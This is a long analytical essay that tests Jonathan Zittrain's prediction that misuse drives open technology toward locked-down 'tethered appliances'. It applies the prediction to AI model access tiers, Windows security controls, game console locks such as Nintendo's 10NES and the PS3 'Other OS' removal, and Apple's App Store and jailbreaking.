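# Will misuse push general AI from open platforms toward tethered appliances?

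## The prediction that abuse of open technology ends in lockdown

General-purpose AI models reach the public in two main ways. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters that determine a model's behaviour so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Others keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface. Developers of hosted models can monitor what users ask, change the model quickly or cut off someone's access. Developers that publish weights can do almost none of this with copies people have already downloaded.

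Whether misuse will push AI toward tethered appliances is a new form of an older question about computers. In 2006 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued that the personal computer and the internet would probably lose the openness that had made them successful. That openness also let in viruses, spam and fraud, and he expected the public to tire of them and turn to machines that only the maker could alter. He expanded the argument in a 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It*. Its subject is lockdown, a change that stops users or outside developers from doing something they could do before, or requires them to get approval for it. Zittrain (2009), in *The End of the Generative Internet*, called the thirty-odd years of freely reprogrammable home computers an anomaly.

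He set no date, and he said lockdown was likely unless the people who valued open computers dealt with the security problem first. That makes the forecast hard to refute outright, so checking each step of the argument separately is more useful.

### Generativity

Zittrain calls the quality at risk generativity, meaning a technology's openness to unplanned uses that anyone can build. The term is unrelated to "generative AI". In the book he defined it as a system's "capacity to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences".

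*The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) divides generativity into four criteria. Leverage is how much effort a tool saves. Adaptability is the range of jobs it can do or be modified to do. Ease of mastery is how little skill people need to use or modify it. Accessibility is how easily people can obtain and control it, given barriers such as price, law and the maker's secrecy. A plough has plenty of leverage for planting but little for other work. An aeroplane is less accessible and harder to master, because it requires money and training. Paper does well on all four criteria. Zittrain's later book added a fifth, transferability, which *Dr. Generative* (Grimmelmann and Ohm, 2010), a mostly admiring review, explains as users' ability to pass their improvements on to others. Zittrain thinks a bad enough failing on any one criterion makes a technology less generative overall.

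For Zittrain, what matters is whether users are allowed to run outsiders' programs, not whether the software is open source. Microsoft kept the code of Windows to itself, yet anyone could write or install a Windows program without asking Microsoft. The TiVo, a digital video recorder, ran on the free operating system Linux, but its owners couldn't add anything to it.

He prizes it because companies are poor at guessing what a general machine is for. Within two years of the 1977 launch of the Apple II home computer, two outsiders had written VisiCalc, the first digital spreadsheet. Apple noticed its computer's sales climbing before it knew the program was on the market.

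### From openness to lockdown

Open technology attracts users and inventors, who in turn attract people who want to exploit them. Zittrain begins his account of abuse with the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. The program guessed passwords and used known flaws to copy itself from machine to machine, and it slowed between 1,000 and 6,000 computers nearly to a halt. Engineers patched the flaws, and a court gave Morris probation and a fine. Nobody changed the design of the network, because any real cure would have stopped computers from running code sent from elsewhere.

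Then very little happened for a decade, which Zittrain attributed to several kinds of luck. Hackers mostly disapproved of destruction, universities hired full-time administrators, home users dialled in for short spells, and virus writers made no money from their work. By 2006 broadband kept home machines permanently online and spammers were paying for hijacked ones. In an autumn 2003 experiment, a researcher connected a PC that posed as a carelessly configured mail relay. Spammers found it within ten hours, and after sixty-six hours they had tried to send 229,468 messages through it to more than three million recipients. Security incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2003.

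The next step in the prediction is that users become afraid. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, a chapter of the book, Zittrain (2008) thought the open internet's momentum would make a lockdown more likely, because people who keep their money, contacts and appointments on a PC have more to lose when it fails. He was answering readers who trusted that momentum to keep the internet open. The breaking point, he thought, could come from a single shocking event or from many small ones over a long period. Warnings on the screen would not help much, because a user who sees that Windows cannot verify a program's publisher cannot judge whether to go ahead, and so wants somebody else to decide.

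At that point users choose the safer product. The argument assumes that buyers remember the virus they had last month but can't foresee what a stranger would have invented for an open machine five years from now, so they don't consider that invention when deciding what to pay. Each purchase may be sensible even if all of them together result in a net loss.

The last step in the prediction is that once a maker can reprogram a product remotely, a court or ministry can order the maker to do so. In 2006, for example, a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable video recorders already in customers' homes.

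Zittrain gives solid evidence that abuse was growing, but much weaker evidence that it was changing what people bought. Some of his own examples are products that were closed for reasons other than security. People bought a TiVo because they liked what it did for television, and by his account its limits on copying owed a good deal to the company's ties with broadcasters and its fear of copyright suits. Microsoft required a licence for anything that outsiders made for its Xbox console and took a share of the proceeds, possibly because it sold the console itself at a loss. The clearest security-driven changes in the 2006 article are signed software and automatic updates on the PC, and those left the PC open to outside programs.

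### Sealed products and revocable platforms

Zittrain calls a product a "tethered appliance" if it has two properties. It is an appliance because it is easy to use and hard to tinker with, and it is tethered because the vendor can change it long after selling it. The maker of an old toaster could not change it after the sale, but DirecTV could reach the satellite receivers its customers already had. Shortly before the 2001 Super Bowl, the broadcaster sent out a signal that searched for tampered access cards and destroyed them, by some reports leaving the words "Game Over" in their memory. In a broader sense that includes online services, a tethered appliance is any product that its maker can monitor, change or switch off after the sale or during use.

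That description fits two different designs, which Zittrain (2008) separated in *The Internet is Closing*, a magazine article from December of that year. One is the box sealed at the factory, like most game consoles or the first iPhone, which runs only the maker's software. He doubted that people would give up their PCs for such boxes unless things got very bad. The other, subtler design is open to outside software, but the owner of the platform can remove it. His main example was Apple's App Store. Another was Facebook, which came under pressure to drop Scrabulous, a popular word game by outside developers, after the makers of Scrabble complained, although it was unclear whether the game infringed anything. Zittrain calls such products "contingently generative", because outsiders can invent things on them only as long as the owner allows it. Two years earlier he had made the same point about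 websites built on Google Maps. Google could withdraw its permission at any time, so he thought it foolhardy to build a lasting business on it.

The magazine article also gives two causes for the closing of the internet, while shorter versions of the thesis give one. Zittrain first mentions security, then businesses' desire for more control over their customers' experience. In an essay drawn from the book's introduction, published with a reply by Reed Hundt as Zittrain and Hundt, *The Future of the Internet*, he omits the business motive and attributes the coming lockdown to "abuse of our open network and hardware by some among us". Any test of the prediction has to consider both motives, since a company with a commercial reason to close its platform will often have a security reason available too.

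### Objections

The most common objection, made repeatedly by the libertarian technology policy writer Adam Thierer, was that open and closed products can coexist. Thierer (2009), in *Cato Unbound Debate*, argued that a decade of warnings about control through software had not come true because digital markets change too fast for anyone to keep control of them. In his 2008 reviews of Zittrain's book, he had called the choice between an open and a closed future false. He wanted a phone that could run any program, even though it slowed down as he added more, while his wife wanted one that worked, and he saw no reason why they shouldn't each have what they preferred.

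In an early draft of *The Theory of Generativity*, the law professor David Post observed that 400 million open PCs do not become less generative when 500 million locked-down TiVos join them.

Zittrain granted in the book that neither model is better for every purpose, and added that closed products develop best when they can borrow from open ones. Skype's founders, for example, began in 2003 with $250,000 and a program that anyone could install on a PC, and its free calls put pressure on companies selling closed telephone equipment. Without a large population of open machines, the founders would have needed a gatekeeper's consent. So Zittrain's worry is about the proportion of open to closed machines. Post's sum works if people buy TiVos in addition to PCs. If they buy them in place of PCs, or stop trying new programs on the PCs they have, the audience for the next Skype shrinks, and inventions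 that need a big audience to be worth anything, such as online auctions (Zittrain's example), may never get going.

That reply is good, but it changes what would count as evidence. Evidence for or against Zittrain now has to show whether open products are still good enough, and used by enough people, to compete. The existence of locked products does not show this, and neither does the survival of a few open ones.

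In the published version of *The Theory of Generativity*, Post (2010) had moved part of the way toward Zittrain. Thierer had pointed to the 100,000 programs in Apple's store as proof that closed platforms innovate. Post accepted the number but doubted that it measured the right thing, because the store was unlikely to offer Chinese users a tool for tunnelling through their government's internet filter. He did not accept Zittrain's claim that open systems cannot sustain themselves against abuse, because he did not see how anyone could know that. This claim is probably the weakest part of Zittrain's theory. Abuse need not end in lockdown if defences like those Zittrain himself proposed work, such as PCs with separate "safe" and "experimental" modes and software that would show users how a program had behaved on other people's machines.

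James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm, also law professors, raised a different problem, which is that it is often hard to say which of two systems is more generative. The Apple II, Zittrain's model of openness, came ready assembled, and it sold partly because buyers did not have to solder. Closing the hardware in this way let many more people program. A phone that blocks everything except a web browser still gives its owner the whole web, including the power to edit Wikipedia. Grimmelmann and Ohm therefore wanted to judge the whole collection of devices and layers over time. They also noted that being tethered and being an appliance are separate properties. A PC that updates itself is tethered but can run any program, while a satellite-navigation unit of that period was sealed, and in most cases its maker had no remote access to it.

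They expected Zittrain to answer that Apple approves every program in its store and can disable one already installed. They did not think this settled the comparison, since Wikipedia's editors also reverse contributions and ban contributors. But they conceded in a footnote that approval beforehand harms generativity more than removal afterwards, because it stops experiments before anyone can judge them. The distinction is useful for AI, where some controls prevent a person from starting and others cut off a user who has done something wrong.

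Zittrain described technology as moving in one direction, from open to closed. Grimmelmann and Ohm instead saw a cycle in which engineers lock down what criminals exploit while new open technologies appear elsewhere. The iPhone, which Zittrain had used as a symbol of the closed future, began accepting outside programs about a year after it went on sale.

A reviewer for the Internet Governance Project doubted that generativity explains anything, and saw it as a result of politics, economics and accidents of history. Zittrain had cited North Korean radios, built to receive only official stations, as an extreme case of a locked device. The reviewer replied that the dictatorship explains the radios' design. Zittrain's argument partly allows for this, since he gave regulators and established firms a role from the beginning, but the objection is a fair warning against inferring motives from a product's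 design.

### A ladder of access to AI

Developers offer AI models on terms that fall roughly into six levels, from loosest to tightest, rather than just open or closed. Fine-tuning, in the second row, means training an existing model further on one's own examples. Vetted access is limited to users whose identity or purpose the developer has checked.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
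|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and retrain the model on their own machines | Withhold the next version; enforce the licence in court |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning | Train a hosted copy further and build products on it | Screen training data, monitor use, withdraw the copy |
| Plain programming interface | Build software that sends requests to the model | Filter requests and answers, replace the model, close accounts |
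| Consumer app | Use the model inside the developer's own product | The same, and decide which features exist |
| Vetted access | Use the model or its restricted abilities after a check | Choose who gets in, and expel them |
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |

The PC in Zittrain's story began open, and the question was whether it would close. Among AI models, only those with downloadable weights resemble it. Hosted models are tethered from the first day, and most people first met AI chatbots as hosted services, which no wave of abuse was needed to bring about. The prediction therefore has to be tested on movement down the ladder, where people lose something they had, and on whether the loosest level keeps up with the others. A model that a company never releases is not a lockdown, because nobody loses anything they had. But if companies regularly kept their strongest models internal,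 the effect on outside inventors would be much the same.

The measuring problem that Grimmelmann and Ohm described also applies here. Downloadable weights are the most adaptable form of access, but large models need expensive hardware and some expertise. A consumer app is far easier to master and to reach. Someone who has never programmed can ask a hosted model to write a program and then run it on an ordinary PC, so a closed layer can make an open one more useful. Vetted access is also hard to rank, because it limits who may use a model and not necessarily what they may do with it. An approved security researcher may get abilities that the public never had. In 2006 Zittrain imagined something similar, which he called a "license to code". It would at first require only that software have an identifiable author, but governments could later use it to revoke a program or bar its writer.

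AI misuse also differs from PC misuse in who gets hurt. Zittrain expected PC owners to accept lockdown because they feared for their own machines. Much AI misuse harms someone other than the user, such as the woman in a faked photograph or the company whose network an intruder enters. Customers have little reason to switch to a stricter chatbot just because theirs could help a criminal elsewhere. Zittrain saw a smaller version of this problem in the owners of hijacked PCs, who might not care what their machines did to strangers. If access to AI tightens after misuse, the pressure will more likely come from developers, governments and victims than from customers choosing safety. That would support his prediction of lockdown but contradict his account of how it happens.

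### Five questions for each case

The objections suggest what to ask whenever access to a technology tightens.

1. What triggered the change? The prediction needs abuse, or fear of abuse, to come first. It makes a difference whether the harm had already happened, whether testers had shown it to be possible, or whether someone merely expected it.
2. Who made the change? Zittrain gave the deciding role to consumers. A company that acts before its customers complain, or on a government's order, is following another path.
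3. What other motive did they have? Royalties, the cost of running a service, copyright suits and the wish to hold off competitors can all produce the same restriction. If a company tightens access where it gains commercially and leaves equally dangerous access alone where it does not, abuse is a poor explanation.
4. What did they later reopen? A restriction that lasts three weeks fits Grimmelmann and Ohm's cycle better than Zittrain's one-way slide. The terms of the return matter too, since access that comes back with an identity check attached is not the access that people lost.
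5. What open alternative remained? An older or weaker substitute may be enough for a hobbyist and useless to a firm competing with the company that closed the door. It may also be enough for the abuser, and then the restriction has cost the public something without stopping the harm.

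## Personal computers and game consoles

Personal computers attracted far more abuse than game consoles, yet their owners can still install almost any program, while a console normally runs only software its maker has licensed. If abuse alone led to lockdown, personal computers would be the more restricted of the two. Much of the difference comes from how the makers earned money, and some from the kind of defence each type of abuse required.

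### Worms and the Windows firewall

The Morris worm of 1988 did little lasting harm. *Computer Security* (1989), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that university experts removed it from most sites within two days, although a few changes to its code could have made it far more destructive. The victims were mainly research centres, which could deal with the worm themselves.

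Fifteen years later, in August 2003, the Blaster worm hit ordinary Windows users through a flaw in a part of Windows that accepts requests from other computers. Microsoft had published a patch in July, but the worm infected unpatched machines without anyone having to open a file. Within days, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that Microsoft would change the firewall settings in new copies of Windows XP. Sasser, a similar worm, followed in the spring of 2004.

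Windows XP already had a firewall. According to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, it would have stopped both worms if everyone had used it, but Microsoft had shipped it switched off and many users never noticed it. Those who switched it on found that it blocked ordinary tasks such as sharing a printer. This fits badly with Zittrain's account, in which frightened customers choose the safer product, because Microsoft had to choose the safer setting for customers even though it was free and already on their machines.

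Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP released in August 2004. ITPro Today's *Windows XP Service Pack 2 with Advanced Security Technologies Review* says Microsoft had been planning a simple bundle of fixes until a worm changed its plans. (The review names Slammer, but Slammer struck in January 2003, and the timing fits Blaster better.) So abuse did cause the change, and it did burden outside developers. InternetNews' *Microsoft* reported the company's warning of major disruption for programs that developers didn't adapt. But a firewall filters connections and doesn't control which programs an owner may install.

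The firewall's effect is harder to measure than Microsoft's figures suggest. In eWeek's *Sasser*, a Microsoft manager said that recovery took 38 days after Blaster and five after Sasser. Sasser came before Service Pack 2, so that improvement must have had other causes, such as a better-rehearsed response. Network worms then subsided for about a year, which is better evidence for the firewall. In late 2008, however, the Conficker worm began to infect millions of PCs, partly through office networks and USB sticks, which a firewall facing the internet does not guard. Microsoft had published a patch shortly before the worm appeared. It responded to the outbreak by offering a $250,000 reward for information about the culprits, but did not restrict Windows to approved programs.

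Microsoft's other controls went further, though most of them left the owner a way out.

| Control | What it checks | Can the owner turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall, on by default from XP Service Pack 2 (2004) | Incoming connections that nothing on the PC asked for | Yes, in the settings |
| Driver signing, compulsory in 64-bit Windows from Vista (2006) | Whether a driver has a valid signature from an identified publisher and is unaltered | Yes, for one start-up or in a test mode |
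| Secure Boot, from Windows 8 (2012) | Whether the program that starts the operating system has a signature the PC's firmware accepts | On most Intel and AMD machines, yes, in the firmware menu |
| Windows RT (2012) | Whether an app comes from Microsoft or its store | No |
| Windows 10 S, later S mode (2017) | Whether an app comes from Microsoft's store | Yes, but the change is one-way |

A driver is a low-level program that Windows uses to control a piece of hardware, and a malicious one can hide other malware from the rest of the system. Secure Boot is designed to block malware that loads before Windows and its defences. Neither driver signing nor Secure Boot shows that software is safe, because a signature only identifies the publisher and reveals tampering. A careless publisher can still sign a driver full of security flaws.

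Driver signing is the closest the PC has come to the "license to code" that Zittrain imagined. At first a publisher could buy a certificate from one of several companies, but from 2016 Windows 10 generally required Microsoft's own signature on new drivers. Security was not the only motive, since Vista could refuse to play some protected films if unsigned drivers were running.

Most new PCs come with Secure Boot set to trust Microsoft's keys, so the main Linux distributions have Microsoft sign a small starter program for them. For Windows 8, Microsoft required makers of Intel and AMD machines to let owners turn Secure Boot off, but for Windows 10 it left that choice to the makers. An owner's freedom to run another system on a new PC therefore depends partly on Microsoft's cooperation, which Microsoft has in practice given.

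### The locked versions of Windows

Microsoft tried to sell a fully locked version of Windows, called Windows RT, which it launched on its Surface tablet in October 2012. Windows RT looked much like ordinary Windows, but it ran on ARM chips, the type used in phones, and accepted outside apps only from Microsoft's new store. Existing Windows programs did not run on it. Developers could have rebuilt many of them for ARM, but Microsoft reserved the traditional desktop for its own software. In July 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold tablets and their parts. Other manufacturers dropped Windows RT, and production ended in 2015.

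The lock alone doesn't explain Windows RT's poor sales, because Apple's iPad was just as locked and sold very well. RT couldn't run existing Windows programs, which were the main reason to have Windows.

Microsoft made a milder attempt to lock down the PC in 2017 with Windows 10 S, which it introduced with schools in mind. It ran on ordinary PC chips and accepted only apps from the store, but owners could switch to a full version of Windows. A year later Microsoft replaced the separate edition with S mode, a setting on some new laptops that owners can switch out of for free. Buyers who feared malware as much as Zittrain expected could buy a locked PC, but locked PCs never became the norm.

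The way Microsoft made money explains much of this. It sold Windows licences, and people bought them to run programs written by other companies. Microsoft took no royalty on those programs, so a general lock would have endangered what customers were paying for. It responded to the worst abuse, the worms of 2003 and 2004, with a firewall. Its tightest lock came eight years later with Windows RT, when it had a store that kept up to 30 per cent of each sale and therefore a new commercial reason to close the system.

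Another reason was technical, in that worms like Blaster could be stopped at the network connection, without anyone judging programs one by one. Not every kind of abuse can be stopped that way, so some makers, unlike Microsoft in 2004, may have no effective defence except approving programs in advance.

### Nintendo's lockout chip

Early game consoles were more open than later ones. Atari's 2600, the leading console in the United States around 1980, ran any cartridge that fitted. Atari's lawyers tried to stop Activision from selling games for it without permission but failed, according to The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*. Other companies followed, many with poor games, and in 1983 a glut of cartridges caused the American market to collapse. When Nintendo brought its Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) to America in 1985, it added a lock that the Japanese version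 lacked.

The lock was a program called 10NES. *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (Rader, 1992), an appeal ruling, explains that a chip in the console acted as the lock and a chip in each authorised cartridge acted as the key. When a player inserted a cartridge, the console ran the game only if its chip received a coded stream of data from the cartridge's chip. The test showed whether Nintendo had authorised the cartridge, but it did not examine the game, so it could not detect a bad game or a harmful program.

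Nintendo controlled quality through the licence that came with the key. It put each licensee's games into cartridges and sold these back to the licensee to market. Each licensee could release only five new games a year and had to keep each game off other companies' consoles for two years.

Nintendo defended the system as a way to control the quality and quantity of games. That is a reasonable response to the 1983 crash, and the limit of five games a year fits it. The two-year rule is harder to justify this way, because a good game appearing on a rival console does no harm to NES owners but does make the rival worth buying. By the time the Los Angeles Times published *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*, Nintendo had an estimated 80 per cent of a $5 billion American market, two competitors were suing it under antitrust law, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. The crash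 explains why Nintendo wanted to control which games reached its console, but the terms it set look mostly commercial.

Atari Games, a successor to part of the old Atari, spent years trying to get around the lock. From 1986 its engineers monitored the signals between the two chips, then peeled the chips layer by layer to read the code under a microscope, but neither method worked. The company took a licence in December 1987. In early 1988 its lawyer obtained a copy of the program from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari was a defendant in a lawsuit over it. Atari used the copy to correct its own transcription and build a substitute chip, the Rabbit, which sent signals that the console could not distinguish from Nintendo's.

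The appeal court upheld an order against Atari's use of Nintendo's program. Copyright does not cover the idea of unlocking a console with a signal, but the court held that it could protect the arbitrary sequence of instructions Nintendo had chosen to generate its particular signal. The ruling therefore strengthened the electronic lock, because a company that worked out the program could still be ordered not to use it.

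10NES was not a lockdown for NES owners under the definition used here, because their consoles had never been open. It did leave publishers with less freedom than they had on the Atari 2600. The PlayStation 3 is closer to what Zittrain feared, because Sony removed a feature from consoles that people already owned.

### Other OS on the PlayStation 3

Console makers that rely on royalties from games have reason to block unlicensed software as well as pirated copies. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* describes how Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, used one security system to block copied games, the Linux operating system and "homebrew", the programs that hobbyists write without a licence. This simplified the design, but it also gave three groups with different aims a reason to break the same system.

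Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in 2006, had an "Other OS" option that let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. Linux ran above a hypervisor, a layer of software that controls which memory and hardware an operating system can reach. Owners could therefore run their own programs without reaching the code that protected Sony's games. Nobody broke the console's main defences for three years.

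In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the option to install Linux, but assured owners of the older model that they would keep it. In the conference talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), the hacking group fail0verflow said that Sony had explained the change as a way to save money. The group did not believe this, because it had found that Linux ran on the slim model without major changes. Sony did have another financial reason to remove the option. Milian (2010), in *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?*, noted that Sony subsidised the console and hoped to recover the loss from royalties on games, and people who wanted only a cheap Linux computer would buy few of those. Whatever Sony's mix of motives, piracy had not yet forced it to remove the option.

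In January 2010 George Hotz, a hacker already known for his work on the iPhone, used Other OS to break into the hypervisor. Linux could request a piece of memory from the hypervisor and later give it back, and the hypervisor was then supposed to cancel Linux's access to it. Hotz disturbed the electrical signals to the memory at that moment, so the cancellation failed. The hypervisor then treated the memory as free while Linux could still write to it. Hotz requested new page tables, which determine what memory a program can reach, until one landed in that piece of memory. By editing that table, he could reach the hypervisor itself.

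The method was unreliable and needed extra hardware, and it did not by itself let anyone play copied games. Sony still released update 3.21 that April, deleting Other OS from the older consoles and giving security as the reason. Owners who refused the update lost access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and to any future games or films that required the update.

The timing supports Sony. Hotz had shown that the feature could serve as a route into the protected system, and Sony removed it within about three months. So the 2010 update looks like a response to feared abuse, while the decision to leave the feature off the 2009 model looks more like a matter of cost and sales. These motives overlap, though, because the abuse Sony feared was mainly piracy, which reduces revenue. A console lock doesn't protect the console's owner the way a firewall protects a PC's owner.

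The removal did not keep the console secure. In August 2010 a company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run copied games and homebrew. In December fail0verflow presented a far more damaging flaw. Sony signed its software to mark it as genuine, using a secret key and what should have been a new random number each time. Sony reused the same number, so anyone with two signatures could work out the key with fairly simple algebra, as a commenter on Slashdot (2010) explained.

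Several hackers said Sony had brought this on itself. fail0verflow thought Other OS had worked as a deterrent, since people who can already run their own code have little reason to break the system. One of its members, pytey, told the BBC, in a report carried by TMCnet (2011), that the removal had made the console "a valid target". Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, made the argument with a table showing how long consoles and other locked devices had lasted. The Wii had lasted a month, the Xbox 360 a year and the PlayStation 3 about four years. In the December talk he recounted the PlayStation 3's time from the day Sony stopped offering Linux on new models and got twelve months, the same as for the Xbox 360.

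Those numbers are suggestive, but the table covers only a dozen or so devices, and they differ in much besides how open they were to Linux. The bigger problem is how Steil assigned motives. Readers objected that he had left out an earlier modification of the Xbox 360's disc drive, made to play copied games. One said that he had written a hack for piracy himself and added restrictions on copying to protect himself legally. Hackers who face lawsuits have a strong reason to say that they did it for Linux. PSJailbreak was a commercial product that appealed to people with copied games, and Steil's own revised table gives piracy as the first motive for breaking the PlayStation 3.

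Still, skilled people largely left the console alone while it ran Linux and began to work on it seriously after the slim model appeared. Sony's second step then angered the people most capable of retaliating. This sequence suggests that Other OS reduced the number of capable attackers, though it also seems to have given the remaining ones a better starting point.

### The lawsuits and the Air Force's consoles

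Sony sued Hotz and others in January 2011, after he published one of the PlayStation 3's most important keys. Sony relied on laws against computer intrusion and against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The parties settled on 31 March, and Hotz accepted a permanent injunction. In PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), Sony's general counsel said the company had sued to protect its intellectual property and its consumers. According to International Business Times' *Sony Settles Lawsuit Against PlayStation Hacker*, the injunction barred Hotz from reverse engineering any Sony product and from helping others get past its protections, and he would owe $10,000 for each violation. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Hotz had the right to open up a machine he owned.

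The owners' lawsuit shows how little protection they had against a change made after the sale. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011), dismissed their claims because they had chosen to install the update. The owners had compared Sony to a carmaker that disables the battery in its hybrids. The judge instead compared it to a carmaker that runs an amusement park for its customers' cars and one day starts admitting only hybrids with the battery disabled. In that case, the cars would still work, and customers would have no right to enter the park.

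That comparison understates what the owners lost, though it is legally neat. Owners who refused the update lost online play, which Sony had advertised as one of the console's main attractions, and access to future games and films. When a device depends on its maker's services, the maker can get owners to give up a feature by withholding those services from anyone who refuses an update, without forcing the update onto the device.

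An appeal court partly disagreed in January 2014. It found no breach of an express warranty, because Sony's terms had warned that updates might remove functions, but it let some of the consumer claims proceed (*Ninth Circuit revives consumer claims against Sony*, 2014). In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, Rivas, Fisher and Pizzirusso (2016) proposed a settlement covering about 10 million consoles, with $55 for owners who could prove they had used Other OS and $9 for others with a valid claim. Sony argued that the vast majority of buyers had not cared about the feature. The trial court refused to approve that deal, and the final one was for $3.75 million, with Sony admitting no fault, according to Courthouse News' *PlayStation Settlement* (2018). That is roughly 38 cents for each console sold, before lawyers' fees, which would not discourage many companies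 from doing the same.

Sony's decision also affected researchers who had bought the console for its processor. The US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, had linked 336 of the consoles into a supercomputer and then ordered about 1,700 more. The update did not stop these machines, because the cluster did not need the PlayStation Network. But new consoles came without Linux, and the laboratory said it would struggle to replace any that broke.

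The Air Force still finished its cluster. It contained 1,716 consoles, according to Graham (2010) in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*. GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* reported that engineers had worked directly with Sony to get the older model. The system cost an estimated 5 to 10 per cent as much as an equivalent one. The laboratory later opened it to universities, whose researchers published results in astrophysics and other fields. According to a history by Army MWR, the US Army's recreation service, the programme ended in about 2015 because the slim model lacked Linux and the PlayStation 4 was difficult to link up in the same way.

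So the main loss was that nobody built the next cluster from consoles. Zittrain thought buyers would overlook this sort of loss. The Air Force was also an unusual customer, since a hobbyist or a small university department could hardly expect Sony to find it a supply of discontinued machines.

### Developer mode on the Xbox One

Microsoft later returned to the idea of giving hobbyists their own space on a console. Its Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 as a locked console, and Microsoft added a developer mode in 2016. An owner who registers as a developer can restart the console in this mode and install home-made apps and emulators (programs that imitate older machines). The mode keeps this software separate from the ordinary system, which runs the games.

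Nobody publicly broke the Xbox One's security for over twelve years, until Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss in March 2026. The attack briefly lowers the processor's voltage at two precise moments while the console starts, which makes the chip skip a memory protection and then jump to the attacker's code. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the chip itself (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, 2026). The attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires soldering.

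Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026) reported a suggestion by the video maker Modern Vintage Gamer that developer mode had probably removed most of the motivation to hack the console, since most people who jailbreak one want emulators. The PlayStation 4, which had no such mode, had been hacked by 2016. A commenter in Hacker News' *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalled a Microsoft developer saying the mode was intended to deter hacking. This explanation is plausible, but it is not the only one. The Xbox One had already gone unhacked for more than two years before developer mode existed, and the PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one, which made it the more rewarding target.

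The console was also very well built. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen 2019), a talk by one of its Microsoft engineers, described a custom chip and software designed on the assumption that an attacker could tamper with everything outside the chip, including the memory and the hard drive. The stated aim was to prevent piracy and cheating. Cheating spoils online games for other players, so besides protecting income, this lock protected customers more than Nintendo's had.

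The PlayStation 3 is still better evidence than the Xbox One that giving owners an approved way to run their own programs reduces attacks. Sony offered one and then removed it, and attacks increased afterwards. The Xbox One had both an approved way and strong security for ten years, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Its developer mode still shows that a company can let owners run their own programs without exposing the games it sells. Bliss lets users run their own programs and also decrypt the games.

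## Phones: the App Store, jailbreaking and Android's checks on developers

Phones have become more open in some ways and more closed in others. Apple's iPhone was closed when it went on sale in June 2007 and opened a year later to programs that Apple had approved. Google's Android, released on phones in October 2008, let owners install programs from anywhere. Thierer thought phones like that refuted Zittrain. In a November 2009 post, he asked how the Droid, a new phone that ran apps from outside Google's store, could exist if everything was closing (the post is filed under the same tag as Technology Liberation Front's *Virginia Postrel Takes on the Zittrain Thesis*, 2011). Since then, courts and legislators have forced Apple to loosen its control, and Google has begun to tighten its own.

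### The App Store's controls

Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, first argued that keeping the iPhone closed would keep it reliable. In a remark that Zittrain quoted, Jobs worried that an owner might load three apps and then find the phone no longer made calls. In October 2007 he promised outside developers tools to write iPhone programs, but said Apple needed until February to work out how to protect owners from viruses and attacks on their privacy. Abuse of iPhones had barely begun, so he was guarding mostly against abuse he expected. The App Store opened in July 2008.

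Apple's main control is code signing. An iPhone runs a program only if it has a valid digital signature that traces back to Apple. Developers pay $99 a year to enrol, then submit each app for review. Apple's staff, helped by automatic scans, check it against guidelines that cover malware, pornography, payments and much else. Apple signs the apps it approves, and the phone won't run an app that anyone has altered since. Separately, a sandbox stops each app from accessing other apps' data unless the owner grants permission.

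Apple can also revoke a signing certificate, which stops the apps signed with it from running on phones already in use. It did this to Facebook in January 2019. Facebook had used a certificate meant for staff apps to distribute an app that monitored the phones of teenagers and adults who were paid to install it. The revocation also disabled Facebook's genuine staff apps, but Apple restored its access within about two days.

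Developers had little recourse in the App Store's early years. Zittrain reported that approved apps sometimes disappeared without explanation, and that Apple had told developers they would breach a confidentiality agreement if they publicised the disappearances.

Governments can use the same controls. In July 2017, much as Post had expected, Apple removed from its store in China many tools for getting round the Chinese government's internet filter, saying that Chinese law required it. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department asked it to. Americans had no other simple way to put the app on an iPhone. Government use of these controls is the last step of Zittrain's prediction, and it didn't depend on any wave of malware.

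### What jailbreakers wanted

A device jailbreak exploits a flaw in the phone's software to switch off the signature check, so the phone can run programs Apple hasn't reviewed. Hackers were running their own programs on iPhones within weeks of the phone's launch. Cydia, a store for jailbroken phones, opened in early 2008, some months before Apple's App Store.

Jailbreakers often wanted ordinary features. They could record video on an iPhone before Apple offered it in 2009, and they had a panel of quick settings years before Apple added one in 2013. In 2010 Apple rejected an app by a British student, Greg Hughes, that synchronised an iPhone with a computer over Wi-Fi. He sold it through Cydia instead, and Apple introduced its own Wi-Fi synchronisation the next year. Apple also hired Peter Hajas, who had written a popular replacement for the iPhone's notifications. Other jailbreakers wanted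 to switch mobile networks or run pirated apps, and security researchers wanted to inspect the system, which Apple later let some of them do on special research phones.

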